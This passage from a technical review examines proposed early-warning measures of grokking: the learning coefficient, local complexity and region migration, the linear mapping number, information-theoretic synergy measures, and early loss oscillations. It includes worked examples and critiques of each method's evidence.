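Cullen and colleagues also derive LLC values for different stages of training. For the late, generalising stage, their formula is K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden units and p is the modulus. In their network for addition modulo 53, each hidden unit has 106 incoming weights, one for each possible value of each of the two numbers, and 53 outgoing weights. Because the unit squares its input, doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones by four doesn't change the network's output. One of the 159 directions in which the unit's weights can vary therefore has no effect, and each of the other 158 adds 1/2 to the LLC. For 1,024 units, the total is 80,896.

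For the memorising stage, they assume that the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and only the outgoing weights learn. The formula then gives between 2,783 and 27,136, depending on how many hidden units respond independently. Random squared sums vary enough that all 1,024 units should respond independently, which gives 27,136. The formulas therefore give the generalising network an LLC about three times higher than the memorising network's, the reverse of the claimed order.

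Cullen and colleagues address this only indirectly. They call the late value a generic reference and note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units, in which case that smaller number should replace K. The LLC would fall below 27,136 only if the network used at most 343 of its 1,024 units, and below the bottom of the range only if it used at most 35. They do not report how many units it uses.

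Their own experiments make this explanation harder to accept. The final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, and they conclude that a wide network is not just a small solution with redundant units added. But the generalising network would have the lower LLC only if about two thirds of its units were redundant at every width. They present the proportional growth as support for the late formula, but it doesn't distinguish the two stages, because the memorising formula's maximum, pK/2, also grows in proportion to width. The absolute values don't distinguish them either, because they depend so strongly on the estimator's settings.

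The late formula also gives too high a value for an LLC computed from training data. With 40% of the table, the training loss depends on 53 outputs for each of about 1,124 pairs, or 59,572 numbers. If each independent direction contributes 1/2, as in the formula, the LLC cannot exceed about 29,800. Even with the complete table, the limit would be about 74,400. The formula gives a higher value because it assumes inputs varied enough to distinguish every quadratic function of 106 variables, whereas each input in modular addition has two ones and 104 zeros. The measured curves are therefore much better evidence for a fall in the LLC than the formulas are.

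### When the LLC rises as a model improves

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares the LLC with a practical test of compressibility on checkpoints of the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. The test rounds each weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and finds the fewest values that keep the increase in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values. Over selected ranges of training, the relation was almost linear, with an R² of at least 0.98. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank versions gave a similar but less regular result.

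The paper treats this as an independent check on the LLC estimates. However, both quantities mostly increased during training, so they could fit a straight line without being closely connected, and plotting compressibility against the training step gave similar curves. The size of the effect also does not match the theory, in which each weight needs roughly (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits, where λ is the LLC and d is the number of weights. An LLC of 300 in a model with 14 million weights would account for only about 0.00002 bits per weight at ε = 0.5. The experiment supports the LLC as a relative measure of complexity within one model, but does not support its absolute values.

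In most of the Pythia models, the LLC rose smoothly throughout training, so a falling LLC is not a general sign of learning. This is consistent with the free-energy formula, which can favour a solution with a higher LLC if its loss is lower, and a language model still has plenty of loss to remove. The formula favours a move to a solution with a lower LLC only when there is almost no training loss left to remove, as on the plateau of grokking.

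## Does the network's function become simpler around the data?

The local learning coefficient measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Other researchers fix the weights and study how the output responds to changes in the input. If a network that has only memorised its training examples computes a function with sharp bends around them, those bends might disappear as the network generalises. In ReLU networks, researchers can look for this change by counting the function's linear pieces.

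A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called its pre-activation, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The unit therefore bends only where its pre-activation is zero, and the whole network is linear between such boundaries. Take a network with one input x and three hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

The units switch on at 0, 1 and 2. The output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there, so the function is a tent with four linear pieces. Three units in one layer can make at most four pieces from a single input, and fewer if two switch at the same point.

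A unit in a second layer can add more than one boundary. For example, ReLU(f(x) − 0.5) switches on at x = 0.5 and off at x = 1.5. With many inputs, each first-layer unit's boundary is a flat surface, and the boundaries of later units fold where they cross earlier ones, as Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) explain in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*. Together these boundaries cut the input space into a huge number of pieces.

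### Counting boundaries near an input

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) estimate how many boundaries pass close to a given input, a number they call the **local complexity**. Around an input x, they choose P random perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_P and mark the 2P points x ± r·v_p, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. In most experiments P is 25 and r is 0.005. They count the first-layer units whose pre-activation is positive at some of these points and negative at others, then pass the points through that layer and do the same for each later layer. The local complexity is the total over all layers, usually averaged over about 1,000 inputs, and computing it requires no labels.

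A local complexity value means little without its radius. For the tent function at x = 0.9 with r = 0.2, the two points are 0.7 and 1.1, and only the unit that switches at 1 changes sign between them, so the count is 1. With r = 1.2, the points are −0.3 and 2.1, and the count is 3.

A large radius also causes errors in deeper layers, because each layer distorts the neighbourhood. Suppose the tent feeds the second-layer unit described above, with x = 1 and r = 0.6. The tent's height is 0.4 at both x = 0.4 and x = 1.6, so the second-layer unit is off at both points and the method misses the unit's two boundaries between them. In a convolutional network (CNN) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Humayun and colleagues found little distortion up to a radius of about 0.014. Above that radius, distortion grew almost exponentially with depth. They used a radius of 0.0001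 for ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the larger photographs of the Imagenette dataset. In a small MNIST network, where they could count the pieces exactly, the estimate rose and fell with the exact count.

### Down, up and down again

In most of Humayun and colleagues' experiments, local complexity fell at the start of training, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. The pattern was clearest in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. During the second fall, boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes from one class to another. They call this **region migration**.

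They checked the movement with SplineCam, a program that computes the exact pieces on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Late in one MNIST run, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 pieces, while two slices of equal area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. In a similar MNIST example, Balestriero and colleagues kept training for about 37 times as long as the network had needed to fit its data, and the number of pieces in their slice halved.

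Most of these image networks did not grok in the usual sense. Test accuracy in the CIFAR-10 CNNs peaked while local complexity was still rising, so these networks generalised before its final fall. Test accuracy did improve late in two other experiments. One used the *Omnigrok* recipe of enlarged initial weights on MNIST, and local complexity did not fall at the start. The other trained a transformer on modular addition, and regions migrated during grokking.

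Humayun and colleagues state that the last fall in local complexity always precedes the delayed improvement, but they give no lead times and no threshold for either event. The evidence from modular addition suggests that local complexity is coincident with grokking. Whether the last fall appears can also depend on the radius of the neighbourhood. In their shallowest MNIST network, it appeared with a large radius but not with a small one.

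### Delayed robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Humayun and colleagues made theirs with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss while keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. **Delayed robustness** is an improvement in accuracy on adversarial examples long after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off.

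In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched ordinary test accuracy after 200,000. In a four-layer MLP trained on 1,000 MNIST images, adversarial accuracy began to rise at around step 10,000, when local complexity also began its last fall. A small language model trained on Shakespeare also became more robust while its local complexity was falling.

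The connection is plausible, because a function with fewer bends and gentler slopes around an image should change less when the image does. But the two measurements cover very different distances. Changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.06, one of the attack sizes used, moves the image a distance of 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7. If both measurements use the same pixel scale, that is more than 300 times the usual radius for local complexity. The attack is also designed to find the most damaging direction, while local complexity is measured in random directions.

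Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, replicated the result on MNIST with a different definition. They add random noise to each unit's constant and calculate the expected density of boundaries at each input. The width of the noise replaces the radius. The late fall in local complexity again coincided with rising adversarial accuracy. They also prove that, under certain conditions, local complexity limits the function's average slope. In practice the slope did not always fall with local complexity, and with ordinary initial weights it sometimes rose sharply instead. They attribute this to growth in another term of their bound, which depends on how strongly the later layers amplify changes.

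Grokking originally referred to late gains in test accuracy, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) treats late gains in robustness as an extension of that idea. Even with the wider meaning, the claim that networks "always" grok is too strong, because some of the networks that Humayun and colleagues trained never showed delayed robustness.

### Normalisation, weight decay and size

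Those exceptions used batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's pre-activation using its mean and spread over the current batch of examples. In the CIFAR-10 networks that used it, delayed robustness either disappeared or came much later. Local complexity was higher, and its final drop was smaller. Balestriero and colleagues explain that batch normalisation places boundaries close to the training data, which works against region migration.

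Humayun and colleagues found that larger networks became robust sooner, both when they increased the width of an MNIST MLP from 20 to 2,000 units and its depth from 2 to 6 layers, and when they widened a ResNet18. More training data had the same effect.

The results for weight decay conflict. A summary table in their paper lists delayed robustness as coming later when weight decay rises from 0 to 1, but according to the text, weight decay can make it come earlier or later. In Patel and Montúfar's two-layer MNIST network, stronger weight decay made local complexity fall earlier. Local complexity therefore has no settled relation to weight decay, the setting that most reliably changes the onset of grokking in modular addition.

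### Is the last fall a numerical artefact?

*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) reproduced both the late fall and the delayed robustness on MNIST, then removed both by changing how the computer carried out the training.

With mean-squared error, the cause was the Adam optimiser. Like AdamW, it divides each update by the gradient's recent size plus a tiny constant. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a typical recent gradient size of 10⁻⁶, the learning rate divided by this sum is about 990 at the default constant of 10⁻⁸ and about 10 at 10⁻⁴. Late in training, the default setting made the updates so large that the loss became unstable. Local complexity began to fall at about the same time, and many units then stopped responding to any training image. With AMSGrad, a version of Adam that limits this amplification, local complexity rose smoothly and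 levelled off, and no delayed robustness appeared. Mehendale and Chopra had similarly removed the late fall in rank from their MLPs by raising the constant.

With cross-entropy, the cause was rounding. The scores grew so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounded parts of the loss and its gradient to zero. In 64-bit arithmetic, local complexity stayed stable and adversarial accuracy did not rise.

Rounding also makes a network look more robust than it is, because PGD needs the gradient to find a damaging change. Van den Beemt and colleagues therefore scaled down the scores before calculating the gradient, and used a stronger set of attacks for the networks trained with mean-squared error. These attacks left the ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with almost no adversarial accuracy. The MNIST networks kept some, so part of their robustness may be real.

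These experiments are strong evidence that unstable training caused the late fall on MNIST. Van den Beemt and colleagues did not test modular addition, so what happens there remains unsettled. They note that higher precision prevented delayed robustness on MNIST, whereas earlier work by Prieto and colleagues found that it helps ordinary grokking. This is a good reason to treat delayed robustness and ordinary grokking as different phenomena.

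*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the fall in local complexity. Some networks develop a few activations that are far larger than the rest. A unit with weights w and constant b has its boundary at a distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from its input x, so one very large entry in x can push the input away from many boundaries at once. Setting the four largest activations in a small language model to zero raised local complexity from 11.7 to 43.1 and reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59% to 2%. Removing four random activations changed little.

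This intervention changes local complexity directly, but it also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so the model may have lost robustness as part of more general damage. In the larger Pythia language models, local complexity fell relatively early in training, without the long delay seen on small datasets.

In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) intervened on the slopes of the pieces, not their number, by penalising the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates small input changes to output changes. They report that networks grokked much sooner than with weight decay. This suggests that a smoother function can help, but it does not show that region migration causes generalisation, because a piece can become flatter without any boundary moving.

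### A fall without a rule to learn

The closest thing to a negative control is a set of MNIST networks that Humayun and colleagues trained on random labels. With more labels to memorise, local complexity rose for longer and its last fall came later. They report that region migration still happens in these networks, but later, so an alarm triggered by the last fall would be a false alarm. But they ran the experiment to study memorisation, and did not define an alarm or count how often one would go off. They report no such control for modular addition.

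Computing time limits how often researchers can take the measurement. Measuring a ResNet18 on full-size photographs took about 28 seconds per 1,000 inputs on one graphics processor, so measuring 100 checkpoints with 1,000 inputs each would take about 47 minutes. Patel and Montúfar kept their tests on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette small partly because their version needs a lot of computation and memory on larger images.

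Local complexity also loses its exact meaning in networks that are not piecewise linear. The modular-addition transformer used GELU units, which bend gradually around zero. One can still count how many pre-activations change sign, but these changes no longer mark the edges of linear pieces. The count also covered only the fully connected layers and left out attention, which combines information from different inputs and is not piecewise linear either.

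### The linear mapping number

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, proposed the **linear mapping number**, which estimates how many different linear functions a network uses across a set of inputs and works with any activation function. It uses the fact that moving in a straight line between two inputs in the same linear piece also moves the output in a straight line.

The linear connectivity of two inputs i and j, L_ij, measures how well straight lines fit the network's outputs between them. Each of the network's outputs is computed at 21 evenly spaced points from i to j and fitted with a straight line, and L_ij is the average r² of these fits. For the tent function, inputs 0 and 1 have a connectivity of 1. Inputs 0 and 2 have a connectivity of 0, because the output rises and falls symmetrically between them, so the best straight line is flat.

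The values L_ij form a matrix with ones on its diagonal. The linear mapping number is the effective rank of this matrix, calculated from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For two inputs, the eigenvalues are 1 + L₁₂ and 1 − L₁₂, so the linear mapping number is 1 if the inputs are perfectly connected, 2 if they are not connected, and about 1.75 if their connectivity is 0.5. A network that computes a single linear function always has a linear mapping number of 1.

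Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, permutations of four objects, and the XOR of two five-digit binary numbers, which compares the numbers digit by digit. They trained on 80% of the possible inputs. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily from when training accuracy reached 100% until test accuracy did too. On addition, the network had memorised its training data by step 200 and generalised by step 7,600.

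That interval includes both the plateau and the rise in test accuracy, so the measure seems to start changing before test accuracy does. But like the weight norm and the spectral entropy, it declines too steadily to show when the rise will begin. A low value alone is not a sign of generalisation either, because an untrained network is close to linear and its inputs are already strongly connected.

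Liu and colleagues nevertheless prefer their measure, the linear mapping number, to the weight norm because it is always 1 for a purely linear network, whose weight norm can take any value. They also interpret the number as a description length, since one could store the network as that many linear functions. However, the description would also have to specify which function applies to which input.

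They also argue that the linear mapping number has a nearly linear relation to test loss between memorisation and generalisation, while the norm has a complicated, curved one. For forecasting, a curve that falls consistently can be just as informative as a straight line. Both comparisons also use the test loss at the same moment as each measure, so they do not test for advance warning.

On the XOR task, the linear mapping number showed a change that the norm did not. After the network had generalised, the number rose briefly and then fell, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between two correct solutions. One handles all four combinations of two digits separately, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 linear functions. The other treats 0,1 and 1,0 as the same case, which gives 5 × 3 = 15. They did not examine the network's internal workings to confirm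 this.

The result depends on which part of the network is measured. Only the function from the first hidden layer to the output changed informatively, while the values for the embedding and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorisation. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. Using every input for addition modulo 97 would require about 44 million pairs and more than 900 million evaluations per checkpoint, so a sample would be needed in practice. Liu and colleagues report no runs that failed to generalise, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

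Few later papers have taken up the linear mapping number. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) note that it is as easy to calculate for GELU networks as for ReLU networks, but their experiments track the information that hidden layers share with the input. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) describes it among earlier explanations of grokking.

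## Do interactions among neurons reveal the transition?

Local complexity and the linear mapping number describe the function a network computes, but not how the network distributes that computation among its neurons. This distribution might change when a network groks modular addition. Knowing only a leaves every remainder equally likely, so a network that has learned the rule must combine information about both a and b, probably across many neurons. A network that has memorised its training pairs might use separate neurons for separate pairs. Researchers can use information theory to look for such a change without knowing the algorithm in advance.

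The **entropy** of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, is roughly the average number of bits needed to record its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a remainder modulo 97 has an entropy of log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, if all remainders are equally likely. The **mutual information** of two variables, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), is how much knowing one reduces the entropy of the other, on average. It is 1 bit for two copies of the same toss and 0 bits for two separate tosses.

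### Information shared between layers

The first attempts compared whole layers. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed measuring how much information a hidden layer T carries about the input X and the label Y. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) associates this approach with two phases, a fitting phase in which I(T; Y) rises and a longer compression phase in which I(T; X) falls. De Mello Koch and Ghosh mark the start of compression as the step where I(T; X) begins to fall, and compare the time scales of compression and grokking. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) attributes the timing of both compression and grokking to the shrinking spread of representations within each class.

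Whether a network compresses depends on its design and on the estimator. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in ReLU networks, although later work found one when the task included irrelevant information. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the compression seen in tanh networks came from injected randomness. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that I(T; X) is infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, which makes estimating it meaningless. Modular addition has finitely many inputs, so I(T; X) is finite, but it can still be uninformative. If a layer responds differently to each of the 9,409 input pairs, I(T; X) is log₂ 9,409, or 13.2 bits, whether the network is untrained, has memorised or has generalised.

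Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, measured mutual information using similarities between examples. They scaled each example's activations to length 1 and put the dot products of all pairs of examples into a matrix G. For n examples, the matrix entropy H(G) is −tr((G/n) ln(G/n)), which is 0 if all the representations are identical and ln n if they are all perpendicular. The mutual information between the first layer and the output is H(G₁) + H(G₂) − H(G₁ ⊙ G₂), where G₁ and G₂ are their matrices and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Tan and Huang computed it on training examples after adding random noise to the inputs.

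In a transformer learning addition modulo 113 and an MLP learning MNIST, this quantity changed sharply as test accuracy rose, while the weight norm began to fall earlier. Tan and Huang consider their measure the better indicator because its timing matches grokking more closely. That timing is a drawback for forecasting, because the measure changes during grokking, not before it. In some cases, the measure also adds little to the spectral entropy of the activations. For example, if the first layer makes all the examples perpendicular, the formula reduces to H(G₂), the entropy of the output alone.

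They also proposed an early warning of grokking based on the difference between the noisy and noise-free values before training accuracy reaches 100%. The difference fell sharply on modular addition and was small throughout on MNIST. They hypothesise that either pattern indicates a run that will grok. The rule needs a test on runs that don't grok, because the two patterns are so different and both come from tasks that do.

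### When pairs are not enough

Two variables can together determine a third even if each is independent of it. For example, if two fair coin tosses are recorded as 0 or 1, their exclusive-or (XOR) is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these three variables are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) defines information as **redundant** if each of two sources contains it, and **synergistic** if it is available only from the two together.

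Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information*, introduced the **O-information** to show which kind dominates in a group of variables. It is the difference between two measures of dependence:

- The **total correlation**, C = ΣH(Xⱼ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ), is the amount by which the separate entropies add up to more than the entropy of the whole group.
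- The **dual total correlation**, B = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − ΣH(Xⱼ | the others), is the group's entropy minus whatever only one variable can reveal.

The O-information is Ω = C − B. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does.

| Quantity, in bits | Three copies of one random bit | Two random bits and their XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the separate entropies | 3 | 3 |
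| Entropy of the whole group | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy that only one variable can reveal | 0 | 0 |
| Total correlation, C | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Dual total correlation, B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| O-information, Ω | +1 | −1 |

XOR is addition modulo 2, and the result extends to other moduli. For two random numbers and their sum modulo 97, Ω is −log₂ 97, or −6.6 bits, the lowest value that three variables with 97 possible values each can have. The task is therefore maximally synergistic before training begins, and training can change only the interactions inside the network.

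Variables can depend on each other and still have an O-information of zero. For two variables it is always zero, however strong the dependence. Redundancy and synergy can also cancel out. For example, combining the three copies with an independent XOR triplet gives a group of six variables with an O-information of +1 − 1 = 0.

### Synergy among neurons

In 2024, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo applied O-information to neurons in a network learning modular addition. They argued that earlier progress measures did not capture interactions among more than two neurons. They grouped the neurons into bins to reduce the number of variables, then searched subsets of up to ten for the strongest synergy and redundancy, and normalised both.

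They call grokking an emergent phase transition caused by synergistic interactions. They describe distinct phases before it, including an early peak in synergy, and argue that these phases can be used to predict when grokking will occur. The early peak is a promising signal, but it predicts grokking only if it appears while test accuracy is still at chance. It could also be a sign of memorisation, and without negative controls its false-alarm rate is unknown.

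Clauw and colleagues also report that weight decay and the initial weights can enhance the emergent phase. But both also change the weight norm and the speed of learning, so the result does not show that synergy itself affects grokking.

### How the estimate can mislead

Grouping neurons can hide the interactions that the measure is meant to find. Suppose the first two bits of the XOR example share a bin whose value is their average. The XOR is 1 exactly when the average is one half, so the bin alone determines it. The interaction among three variables has become a dependence between two, and the O-information of two variables is always zero. A different grouping would have preserved the synergy.

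The result also depends on how entropy is estimated. Clauw and colleagues used a Gaussian copula, which converts each variable's values to ranks, rescales the ranks to follow a normal distribution, and computes the entropies as if the variables were jointly normal. Under that assumption, Ω depends only on the correlations between pairs of variables. The method can still detect some synergy. For example, Ω is about −0.21 bits for two independent normal variables and their sum plus noise, if the noise has the same variance as each variable. But the XOR of two independent random bits is uncorrelated with either bit, so the method would give zero instead of −1 bit. It would also miss the synergy between two random numbers and their sum modulo 97, the relation the network has to learn. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar Gaussian assumption for the activations of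 reinforcement-learning agents.

Limited data can make independent variables appear synergistic. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, simulated three independent variables, each sorted into ten levels. With 1,684 samples, the average estimate was −0.377 bits instead of zero, and a standard correction brought it only to −0.142. With 50 levels and 10,000 samples, the estimate was −3.11, more than halfway to the minimum of −5.64. Fifty levels give 125,000 possible combinations, so most never appear in the sample and the estimated entropy of the whole group is too low.

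These figures apply to values sorted into levels and do not carry over directly to a Gaussian copula. The direction of the bias also depends on the data, since Gehlen and colleagues found that truly synergistic triplets looked more redundant than they were. A change in the estimate during training could therefore come partly from a change in its bias. One check is to shuffle each variable's values separately, which destroys any real interaction, and then measure how far the estimate is from zero.

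Searching many subsets makes such errors more serious. Twenty bins have 616,455 subsets of three to ten bins. If the true value were zero for all of them and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the most extreme estimate would typically be more than four and a half standard deviations from zero. Overlapping subsets have related errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but a fair baseline still requires running the same search on shuffled data. Searching subsets of individual neurons is infeasible, since 100 neurons have about 17 trillion subsets of size ten.

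Larger subsets also have a wider range of possible values. The O-information of n binary variables lies between −(n − 2) and n − 2, so its minimum is −1 for three variables and −8 for ten. Normalising makes subsets of different sizes easier to compare, but dividing by a curve's own highest value would only be possible after the run ended.

### Output scores in a tensor network

*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues, 2025) studied interactions among a classifier's outputs instead of its neurons. The classifier was a matrix product state, a chain of small arrays of numbers with one array for each input. The chain produces a score for each class. Matrix product states come from quantum physics but run on ordinary computers. Training updates the arrays one neighbouring pair at a time, and each pass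 along the chain and back is called a sweep.

They trained one classifier to distinguish dresses, sneakers and bags in images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels, and another to distinguish cropland, olive trees and grapevines from 43 features of satellite data. In both classifiers, the O-information among the three class scores began strongly negative. For the clothing images, it jumped above zero around sweep 8 or 9, when accuracy also improved. For the satellite data, it rose around sweep 46 but stayed negative, and final test accuracy was only about 28–50%, depending on the class.

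The sign of the O-information therefore separated the two classifiers, but only at the time of the improvement, so it is a coincident measure. Pomarico and colleagues also note a moderate peak one sweep before the jump. This peak appeared in both tasks, so an alarm based on it would have gone off falsely for the satellite classifier. The clothing run is also not grokking in the usual sense, because overall training accuracy levelled off near 70%, with no memorisation step and no plateau after it.

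The error bands around their curves are also little help in judging whether the result would recur in another run. They show the spread across the six possible orders of the three scores. In theory the order doesn't affect the O-information, so the spread reflects only estimation error.

A positive O-information is also not generally a sign of successful classification. For example, a perfect classifier might give the correct class a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, with all three classes equally common. Each score then has an entropy of 0.918 bits, and the joint entropy is 1.585 bits for any two scores and for all three. The O-information is 1.585 + 3 × (0.918 − 1.585), or about −0.42 bits. It is negative because once one score is known to be 0, one of the other two must be 1 and the other 0.

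Pomarico and colleagues also measured **transfer entropy**, which is how much the past of one variable helps to predict the next value of another when the second variable's own past is already known. If B is a series of coin tosses and A repeats each toss one step later, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from B to A and zero from A to B. They applied it to the parts of the network belonging to each class. The variables were the histories, over the training sweeps, of each input's local magnetisation, a number that indicates the input's contribution to the classification.

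The tasks differed most clearly in the transfer from the sneaker part to the dress part, compared with the corresponding transfer in the satellite classifier. The difference was largest at a delay of three sweeps, with a z-score of 1.52. At two sweeps, including only the strongly magnetised inputs raised the z-score from 1.52 to 2.78. The paper interprets this as the sneaker part driving the dress part. But a z-score of 1.52 is below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the same pattern could arise if sneakers were simply easier to learn and both parts responded to the same training updates. The calculation also averages over the whole training history, so it can't show when the transition happens or give warning of it.

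### Would more synergy make grokking emergent?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter test than a negative O-information. A system's behaviour counts as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, they divide the information as

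I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

If Y is the XOR of two random bits, all the information the bits carry about Y is synergistic. Synergy in this sense is defined relative to an outcome, Y, but O-information doesn't include an outcome. Neurons could interact strongly in ways unrelated to the answer, so Clauw and colleagues would still need to show that the synergy they measured concerns the correct remainder.

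The result also depends on what counts as a part. The correct answer is purely synergistic throughout training if the parts are the two input numbers, but the amount of synergy can change if the parts are neurons or groups of neurons. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not specify the parts, the outcome, the time scale or the definition of redundancy, and they recommend testing several choices.

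Whether there is any synergy can depend on the definition of redundancy. A common definition is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). If Y records two independent coin tosses, X₁ and X₂, each toss provides 1 bit about Y and together they provide 2. This definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, although the tosses share no information and do not interact.

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy during memorisation to synergy at the jump in generalisation. They reason that when an answer depends on several parts jointly, improving one part alone brings almost no benefit, so training finds redundant solutions first. They cite Clauw and colleagues' findings as partial support. The clothing classifier moved in the opposite direction, from synergy to redundancy, but that result does not refute the conjecture because it concerns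 output scores and includes no outcome. If the conjecture is right, synergy would be a coincident measure, because the shift occurs at the jump.

Some researchers doubt that there is a sudden change to explain. Riedl and Rosas cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that apparently emergent abilities in language models can be artefacts of how researchers score them, and *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) notes a similar doubt about grokking and accuracy. Accuracy can jump while the model's outputs change smoothly, but this cannot fully explain the sudden change in modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues also saw a sudden drop in test loss. Riedl and Rosas reply that their criterion does not depend on how performance is scored.

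One could also accept the measurements and still see no use for the word "emergent". Nanda and colleagues explained the jump without it, and using it does not improve the forecast. The word also has competing definitions. One rival theory compares how strongly causes determine effects in detailed and simplified descriptions of a system. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports the criticism that choosing the simplified description to maximise this strength can let "a distortion in the map obscure the territory".

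Riedl and Rosas answer that without a shared criterion, researchers cannot compare or disprove claims of emergence. They also cite evidence from trained language models, where disabling the more synergistic attention heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. For grokking, they predict that a regulariser that suppresses interactions among many parts should delay or prevent generalisation while leaving memorisation intact. Training with such a regulariser would test whether grokking requires synergy, whatever one calls the transition.

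## Can the path of training predict grokking before it happens?

Most of the measures so far describe a network at a single checkpoint, but two networks with identical weights can be changing in different ways. One may be converging while the other oscillates. Researchers have therefore looked for early signs of grokking in the loss curve, the sequence of weight updates, and the gradients, which the optimiser uses to change each weight. Some of these signals take almost no extra computation to record, because training already produces them.

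### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

The proposal that requires the least computation uses only the training loss. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues found that grokking often came with sudden spikes in the loss, which they called slingshots. Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, asked whether oscillations in the loss at the start of training could be used to predict which runs will generalise. If so, researchers could stop the other runs early.

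A Fourier transform can measure such oscillations. As a made-up example, suppose the loss at eight successive steps is 4.2, 3.7, 2.8, 2.3, 2.2, 1.7, 0.8 and 0.3 in one run, and 4.2, 3.3, 3.2, 2.3, 2.2, 1.3, 1.2 and 0.3 in another. Both follow the same straight decline from 4.0 to 0.5. Subtracting that decline leaves values of 0.2 and −0.2, which change sign every two steps in the first run and every step in the second. The transform therefore finds a slow wave with two cycles in the first run and a fast wave with four cycles in the second.

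The **spectral energy** is the total strength of the waves. Up to a constant, it equals the sum of the squared remainders, so computing it doesn't require a Fourier transform. That sum is 0.32 in both runs, so the spectral energy alone doesn't distinguish slow waves from fast ones. It also depends heavily on removing the decline first. In the example, the decline has a variance of 1.31, about 33 times that of the oscillations. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues describe this step confusingly. They say they measure low-frequency waves, but also that they remove slow changes with a low-pass filter, which would keep slow changes and remove fast ones.

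Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on permutations of five objects, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they compared the spectral energy of the first 400 steps with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. Maps of the two quantities looked similar, and generalisation was most common with small learning rates and small weight decay. But they give no threshold, correlation or classification score, so it is unclear how many runs the method would have sorted correctly.

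The method is meant to predict whether a network will generalise, not when. Every run that generalises counts as grokking, even without a long delay. The negative cases are uncertain because training stops at 10,000 steps, so a run that needed 12,000 would have counted as a failure. One run on half the addition table memorised its training data within 300 steps but did not generalise until about step 7,000.

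The signature may also just detect a learning rate that suits the task. The learning rate affects both the early loss curve and the final accuracy, so the two maps could look alike even if the oscillations had no connection with generalisation. The measure isn't a simple substitute for the learning rate, since large rates increased the oscillations without directly producing grokking. However, the first 400 steps also include memorisation, so the energy could partly reflect how quickly a network fits its training data. Comparing seeds under identical settings would be a better test. (Early oscillations return as a baseline when researchers score forecasts on runs that never generalise.)

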